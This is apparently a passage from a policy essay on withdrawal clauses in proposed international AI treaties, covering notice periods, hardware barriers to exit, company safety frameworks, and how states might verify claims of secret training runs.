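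The example assumes that the treaty releases the other members when the first one leaves. In a treaty between two states, this happens automatically. Article XV has no such provision for a treaty with many members, so the others would have to give notice themselves. If they gave notice on February 1, they would be free to leave one month after the departing state, however long the notice period was. One added sentence could fix this by letting any member leave on the same day as a state that has given notice.

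The example also treats everyone as equally advanced. If the remaining members have a lead, they can start later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much later with a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both pause and the follower then secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stays paused. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

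But in the model, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the same follower could catch up faster the later it starts. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, not as estimates, but the growth rate is close to a recent trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

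Gan's model concerns secret cheating, but its catch-up times also apply to an open exit. The notice period plus the catch-up time must be at least as long as the time the other states need to restart. If they need six months, as in the example, the minimum notice is six months minus the catch-up time. This assumes the worst case, in which the departing state is ready to train the moment it leaves.

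| Months into the pause | Minimum notice, weaker follower | Minimum notice, follower with equal computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.6 months |
| 12 | None | 3.6 months |
| 24 | About 1 week | 4.8 months |

Even the NPT's three-month notice period would be more than enough for two years against a weaker follower. If the follower has equal computing capacity, three months becomes too short within the first year, and Finke's four months within the second. A notice period that suits a new agreement can therefore be too short by the time a party withdraws. Drafters could lengthen it on a schedule or limit the growth of computing capacity.

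They could also shorten the time members need to restart, for example by keeping some facilities ready. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9 of the pause if the leader can restart immediately, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. But a state that can restart quickly when a rival leaves can also leave quickly itself, so each side's preparations give the other less warning.

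A treaty need not set one period for every case. The danger Finke describes threatens all members at once, so they could respond together by raising the training limit, without anyone leaving. The MIRI draft's Executive Council can change the treaty by consensus, and the head of its technical body can change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. Individual exit would then matter only if one member wanted to respond to an outsider and another member blocked the response. That could easily happen if the outsider were an ally of China or the United States.

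### Technical barriers to exit

Notice and disarmament both depend on the departing state following the treaty's procedure. The suspensions of the INF, CFE and New START treaties show how easily a government can avoid a notice period. Scher and colleagues therefore mention three ways to build barriers into the hardware, but their draft includes none of the three.

The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either one permanently shut off the other's. They could require all new chips to have locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing a license. Or they could put important data centers in third countries, where other members could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. All three would work the same way whether a state called its step a withdrawal, a suspension or nothing.

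Licenses look safer than shut-off switches. A switch destroys the chips as soon as one side uses it, and a false alarm or a hacker could set it off. If a license lapses by mistake, the other countries can renew it and the chips will run again. But licenses give every country that must approve them power over the others' economies, which it could use in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A government would also have to trust that its rival had not secretly bypassed the locks on the rival's own chips.

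Weaker technical measures don't stop a state from leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an analysis of chips with built-in controls, explains that if an agreement uses the chips only to verify compliance, other states would have to respond to a violation by other means, probably including ending their own compliance. Shared export controls on chips have a similar weakness. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

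The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has the most elaborate proposal for using location as a barrier. Its Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Both countries would keep building data centers, but the United States would put its new ones in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada.

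The idea is that neither country could defend a data center so close to its rival. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, says that if the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data center before the other could seize it. Both would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", sized to reflect the balance between them before the deal. The author thinks that sites farther from the rival would make a war over them more likely. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions shut-off switches under the rival's control as another way to destroy the new chips.

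Plan A treats exit as likely. One of its authors puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years at about 50%. If the new data centers were gone, a state that left would need a year or more to replace them, rather than the five months it would take to convert them. Every other state would face the same delay, so none would gain much by leaving first.

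The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly directing its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as the United States. Placing the data centers abroad would require both changes, because the United States would have to make private companies build in Mongolia, and each government would have to let others check that its demolition charges worked. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host some of the most valuable military targets in the world.

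Such barriers would also have to be in place before any member wanted to leave. Finke hopes for hardware that lets members halt one another's AI development but assumes they don't have it, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply.

### Whether disarming first is compatible with a right to leave

Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws under Article XV loses its large data centers and advanced chip-making equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence afterward, other members could attack it. It is no longer subject to the treaty's inspections and decisions, but a member that stays can keep its chips and continue using them for existing AI. For a country with a large AI industry, leaving lawfully would therefore be worse than staying in almost every way.

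Scher and colleagues intend this, because they think no state should be allowed to build superintelligence, in or out of the treaty, and a right to leave and build it would defeat the purpose. If a state outside the treaty tries to build it, they want members to stop that state, by force if necessary, rather than leave and race against it. Legally, a withdrawal clause can carry such conditions. States that joined would have accepted them, and a state with no large clusters could leave without losing much.

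The conditions still fit badly with the standard clause they follow, which exists for a state that believes the treaty has become a danger to it. Suppose a government finds that a rival is using inspections to steal military secrets from its data centers. It could decide that its supreme interests were in jeopardy and give notice, but it would then have to destroy the data centers it was trying to protect, or transfer them to a place its rival had approved. The right to withdraw would only let the state end its membership, so for a major AI power the draft is closer to a permanent treaty.

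Plan A's reserve of chips comes closer to a real right to leave, because a departing state keeps roughly the relative position it had before the deal. It loses only what it built under the agreement. That seems fairer, and a government might accept it when joining. It is also more dangerous if superintelligence is as close as MIRI fears, because both sides could start racing again with the chips they had kept.

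Article XV also does not specify what happens if the state fails to disarm. The withdrawal appears to take effect after twelve months even if the state still has its chips. The state would remain responsible for having violated the treaty during its last year, but the treaty would no longer bind it. The drafters could make withdrawal conditional on certification, so a state would stay bound until it gave up its chips, much as the Mine Ban Convention keeps a state bound while it is at war. But the Executive Council acts by consensus, so if it had to approve the certificate, the United States or China could block the other's withdrawal indefinitely.

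The article also sets no schedule for removing the chips, so a state could keep all of them until the eleventh month and then refuse to remove any. If it had to disable a quarter of them every three months, a refusal would be obvious after three months, leaving the other states nine months to react while the treaty still bound it.

A small or medium-sized state might well comply, because it would have few chips to give up, would depend on the coalition for new ones, and would face a credible threat of force. A state that left because it wanted fewer inspectors, and had no plans for superintelligence, would also have little reason to risk an attack by keeping a forbidden cluster.

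The United States and China are the members whose exit would matter most, and neither would be likely to comply. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will not destroy its most valuable technology because a treaty it is leaving requires it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the threat to bomb their data centers is hard to believe, and Finke is probably right to assume that reputation would be the main restraint on great powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea, a far weaker country.

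A major power that wanted to leave would have easier options than withdrawing under Article XV. It could accuse the other major power of a material breach and suspend the treaty at once, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, or it could expel the inspectors first and give notice later, as North Korea did. Either way, it would keep its AI chips, and the other members would lose most of the warning that the twelve months' notice is meant to give them.

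## Requiring states to justify leaving an AI agreement

A major power that wants to leave an AI treaty will probably keep its chips whatever the treaty requires. Drafters could include a less demanding requirement that a departing state give a reason other governments can check. Existing AI commitments don't require this.

### Exit terms in existing AI commitments

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 35 lets a party leave at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a state whose notice arrived on January 10 would leave on May 1.

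These loose terms suit this convention because a government would gain little by leaving it. Members must keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but the convention excludes national defense and mostly does not apply to systems still in development. Members may also exempt activities that protect their national security. A member could therefore train a military model of any size without leaving.

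The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Under it, companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable, although its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) sums up the terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Press accounts mention no exit terms, so a company that changed its mind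 could apparently just stop complying.

Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety rules that take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards for its riskiest models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

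OpenAI's competitor clause is a private version of a named event, and as written it is stricter than the standard clause. Outsiders can see whether a rival has released a model, though they may disagree about whether its safeguards were comparable. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and it can rewrite the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the competitor clause may not survive in its current form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes the company pausing training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

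Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Unlike OpenAI, which keeps its safeguards unless a rival defects, Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

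Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful developers moved ahead, but its policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company changed its commitment over an event it expected, much as Brazil wanted the NPT to let states leave over circumstances that "may arise". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic author, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the British research center GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Clauses like OpenAI's add to this risk because they can let a company cite another's exit as a reason to leave.

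### What other draft treaties require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations, the limit that the MIRI draft also uses. Article XIII copies the standard withdrawal clause and requires a withdrawing state to give the UN Secretary-General six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events. In a dispute, the parties need only consult and look for a peaceful settlement, so nobody would rule on whether the statement was true. Members could discuss a withdrawal at their meetings, held at least once a year, or over a shared hotline for suspected violations, but the draft doesn't require a meeting about one.

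*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would examine any model above a computing threshold. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The recommended provisions include no exit clause. If governments signed a treaty with only those provisions, the default under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would be that no member could leave.

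A member of the conditional treaty might not need to withdraw, because it could keep training models until an institute objected, and that institute might be its own. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. A government could then avoid a pause by pressuring its testers, without giving notice of withdrawal.

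Finke would keep an exit for extraordinary events, and rates this kind of condition low on accuracy and verifiability but high on preserving sovereignty. The paper does not settle what members should do about a withdrawal they consider illegitimate. Arms control and trade law offer six answers. None of these AI drafts makes withdrawal depend on any of the six, though several contain elements that drafters could adapt.

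### Listing the events and proving them

A closed list would replace "extraordinary events" with named ones, such as another member training above the limit or an outsider completing a data center of a stated size. The American and British draft of 1962 had such a list, but negotiators dropped it during the Moscow talks. The CFE Treaty names a build-up as grounds for withdrawal, but no state has cited it to leave. The closest AI equivalent is OpenAI's competitor clause.

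The entries would need careful wording. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the list covered every harmful AI incident, a state could have left on almost any day that year. Finke also warns that someone could deliberately cause incidents to influence a decision about relaxing a treaty's limits. A government that wanted to leave could do the same. An event that depends on another state, such as a rival's refusal to admit inspectors, would be harder to stage.

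A list of events that justify withdrawal would not by itself force a state to reveal much secret information, because the state can name an event without showing how it knows about it. But a government that fears something missing from the list may refuse to join. A member facing an unlisted danger could also suspend the treaty under general international law, as governments did with the INF and CFE treaties.

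Drafters could instead keep the open wording but require evidence. No treaty with the standard clause requires evidence, but the escape clause in world trade rules does. A state leaving an AI treaty might have to submit satellite images, chip sales records or the results of tests on a rival's model. Under Anthropic's policy, the company publishes reports on the risks of its models, redacts sensitive details and aims to have outsiders review the reports. A treaty could similarly combine a public statement with a confidential annex for inspectors.

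This option exposes more secrets than the others. Evidence about a hidden data center shows the rival what the accuser's satellites or informants can see, and test results may reveal how advanced the accuser's own models are. Detailed evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council intercepted calls, satellite photographs and drawings of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, and investigators later found no such laboratories. A state could evade the duty most easily by declaring everything classified, but it could also submit large numbers of irrelevant documents.

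### Findings and inquiries

A treaty could require a state that wants to leave over an alleged violation to ask a technical body whether the violation occurred. Inspectors, rather than either government, would then decide by a set deadline. The IAEA's Board has made comparable findings about North Korea's and Iran's compliance, but no state had to obtain one before leaving.

Scholefield and colleagues propose routine inspections for AI, or challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a member can request when it suspects another of cheating. They suggest that an international institution might do the inspecting, to reduce suspicion between states. The same inspectors could decide which states may leave, although the proposed inspections would not be used for that.

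The body would need a narrow question to answer. Finke discusses a council of experts that would judge whether AI had become safe enough to relax the treaty, and expects governments to disagree with it. They may care more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control, for example, or accept more risk than the experts do. A council asked whether events were "extraordinary" would have the same problem, but inspectors asked a narrow question, such as whether a building contains 2,000 undeclared chips, would not.

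Findings about what a model can do fall somewhere in between. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Britain's institute has said that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A state that leaves because of a rival's model would therefore get a much less certain answer than one that leaves because of a rival's chips.

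Great powers would resist giving inspectors this role. Rusk assured senators in 1963 that the United States would answer to no tribunal if it left the test ban, and a treaty that made the country answer to inspectors would be harder to get through the Senate. An accused state could also refuse access, so the treaty would have to specify what a refusal means.

A related rule would stop an accused state from leaving until an inquiry into its conduct had ended. It targets cases like North Korea's in 1993, when the country announced its withdrawal within weeks of the IAEA demanding a special inspection. The Covenant of the League of Nations had a broader version, which let a member leave on two years' notice only if it had fulfilled all its international obligations. Japan gave notice in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Nobody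 enforced the condition when Japan left two years later.

In an AI treaty, the rule would keep a state legally bound while inspectors looked into a suspected training run, so any prohibited activity in the meantime would still be a violation. But a hostile member could keep a state from leaving by making repeated accusations. Drafters could limit this by letting only the technical body open an inquiry, and by having each inquiry close automatically after, say, 90 days. The accused state would still have to open sensitive sites to clear its name, and governments that expect false accusations might not join.

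The rule also gives a state that plans a secret training run a reason to give notice of withdrawal before anyone suspects it of cheating, just as the mine ban's wartime rule favors states that leave before an invasion.

### Conferences and votes

A mandatory conference is the least demanding requirement for a departing state. The 1962 draft required one before a state gave notice of withdrawal, while the CFE and Open Skies treaties require one afterward. The conferences under those two treaties did not stop Russia or the United States from leaving, because both had already decided to do so.

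An AI conference might have more to offer than the mine ban's members, who could do nothing about the Russian army in 2025. Members of an AI treaty could inspect a suspected site, raise the training limit for everyone or cut off an outsider's supply of chips. A government that really feared a rival might prefer one of these to leaving. The conference would have to meet within a week or two, during the notice period, because a member threatened by an outsider couldn't safely wait through a separate delay. Miotti's annual meetings provide a forum but would usually come too late.

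The departing state decides what to tell the conference, so it doesn't have to reveal secrets, but it can also attend without saying anything useful. Because states keep this control, the rule gives them little reason to stay out of the treaty.

Automatic review would go further by requiring the other parties to vote on whether the stated reasons met the clause. The vote could not stop the state from leaving, but it could decide the consequences, such as whether members kept selling it chips. In Resolution 1887, the Security Council promised to take up any withdrawal from the NPT without delay, but it set no test for the reasons. The mine ban convention's members came closer to such a review in December 2025, when they declared that no state may suspend the convention, but they attached no penalty.

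Such a vote needs to track the evidence only roughly, since in the earlier two-state example even a rough ability to recognize pretexts made the treaty worth joining. But governments often vote with their allies, and under a consensus rule one ally of the departing state could block any finding. Trade law reverses the rule, so that a panel's decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it or the loser appeals. After 2019 the appeals body lacked enough judges to hear cases, so losing governments could block a decision just by appealing.

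Review would work worst in the most important case, a departure by the United States or China. They are the only two members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, so if one left, the only reviewer would be its main rival.

### A claim of secret training

Suppose A and B belong to a treaty with Miotti's limit of 10^24 operations and six months' notice. On March 1, 2030, A's intelligence service concludes that B is running 2,000 H100 chips at a site it never declared. At the speed per chip given earlier, the site performs 10^18 operations a second and reaches the limit in under twelve days.

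Under Miotti's self-judging clause, A gives notice the same day, describes the event in a sentence and leaves the treaty on September 1. B denies everything, and nobody has to visit the site. By September the site could have performed about sixteen times the permitted number of operations while the treaty still bound A. If A had invented the site, it could have given an identical notice, which would also take effect on September 1.

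With a closed list of reasons for leaving, A can leave only if it accuses B of training above the limit. If A decides for itself whether that happened, it still leaves on September 1, but it has made a specific claim that an inspection or a defector could later disprove. If the treaty requires that the violation actually happened, A and B will disagree about whether it did, and without a tribunal they will have no way under the treaty to settle the dispute. B might also have found a way to train an equally capable model within the limit, using a tenth of the computing power. A would then have no listed reason to leave.

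If the treaty requires a technical finding before a state can leave, State A gives the chips' location to inspectors, who must report within 30 days. If they find the chips running a prohibited training job, A can leave on March 31, when the site will have done at most 2.6 times the computation allowed. If they find an empty building, A can't leave, even though State B may have moved the chips.

B might also refuse the inspection. If the treaty counted a refusal as confirmation of the accusation, B could not gain by stalling, but A could leave early by making a false accusation about a secret military site that B would not open. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by letting a state cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection. Inspectors under an AI agreement could similarly count chips and read power meters without copying B's data, though this would show only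 that B had the capacity to break the limit.

| Situation | Self-judging clause | Closed list, if the event must be real | Technical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is cheating and inspectors can show it | A leaves September 1 | A leaves September 1, but B disputes its right to | A leaves March 31 |
| B is cheating but has hidden the evidence | A leaves September 1 | A may leave, but cannot prove its right to | A must stay or break the treaty |
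| B is innocent and A wants a pretext | A leaves September 1 | A has no right to leave, but nobody can rule on it | A must stay, unless B refuses inspection |

A finding therefore works well in the first and last cases and badly when B has hidden the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that inspectors confirm 70% of real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of false charges. The chance that B is cheating is then 93% if they confirm the charge and still 24% if they don't. Few governments would stay in a treaty with a 24% chance of a violation that they thought threatened their survival.

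It is therefore safer to use a finding to speed up an exit than to require one for every exit. The treaty could let A leave as soon as inspectors confirmed the charge, and otherwise let A use the self-judging clause with the full six months' notice. The CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice on either of its two grounds for leaving, so a state gained nothing by choosing the one it would have to prove. A shorter wait after a confirmed charge would give A a reason to submit its evidence.

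### Unforeseen advances and secret evidence

The harder cases are dangers that no drafter thought to list. Finke notes that a limit on computing power doesn't stop progress, because developers keep improving their data and algorithms. Miotti's draft describes its thresholds as imperfect and provides for a yearly review. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who would revise such thresholds every couple of months. Members could update a list of events on the same schedule, but a member about to benefit from an omission would have a strong reason to delay.

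Listing a capability instead of a quantity of computing power still leaves the difficulty of determining whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's policy says the company can't yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. One of its thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, defined partly as achieving in one year what would otherwise have taken two. If computing and algorithms together normally improved ninefold in a year, for example, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year to meet that part of the definition. The comparison requires a record of earlier progress over at least three generations of models, and some judgment about whether AI caused the change.

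A company has the data to apply that test to itself, but a foreign government usually wouldn't. By the time inspectors had gathered enough data to confirm the acceleration, the other members might be too far behind to catch up. This is a strong reason to keep some self-judging exit in an AI treaty, even though a government that merely wants to race could also use it.

Secret evidence is easier to handle when it is only needed to direct inspectors to a site. In February 1993, the IAEA's Board saw American satellite photographs of the suspected waste sites in North Korea before it backed a special inspection. If North Korea had let the inspectors in, they could have taken their own samples, and other governments would not have had to trust the photographs. The drawback was that North Korea later accused the agency of working from American intelligence. Knowing a location is also less useful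 for AI than for nuclear waste, since B could delete a model or move it to another country within hours.

A treaty could have a small panel with security clearances review evidence that has to stay secret. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI testing, in which public auditors with clearances would run evaluations of critical risks. This seems workable within one country, but it is hard to imagine who would clear a panel for an agreement between the United States and China. An intelligence agency also may not want to show its sources, even to an ally.

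Sometimes naming the site would by itself expose the source. If A learned about the hidden chips from one of the few engineers who work there, a request for an inspection could get that person arrested. A might reasonably prefer to leave under the self-judging clause, even if that means waiting the full six months and letting other governments suspect a pretext.
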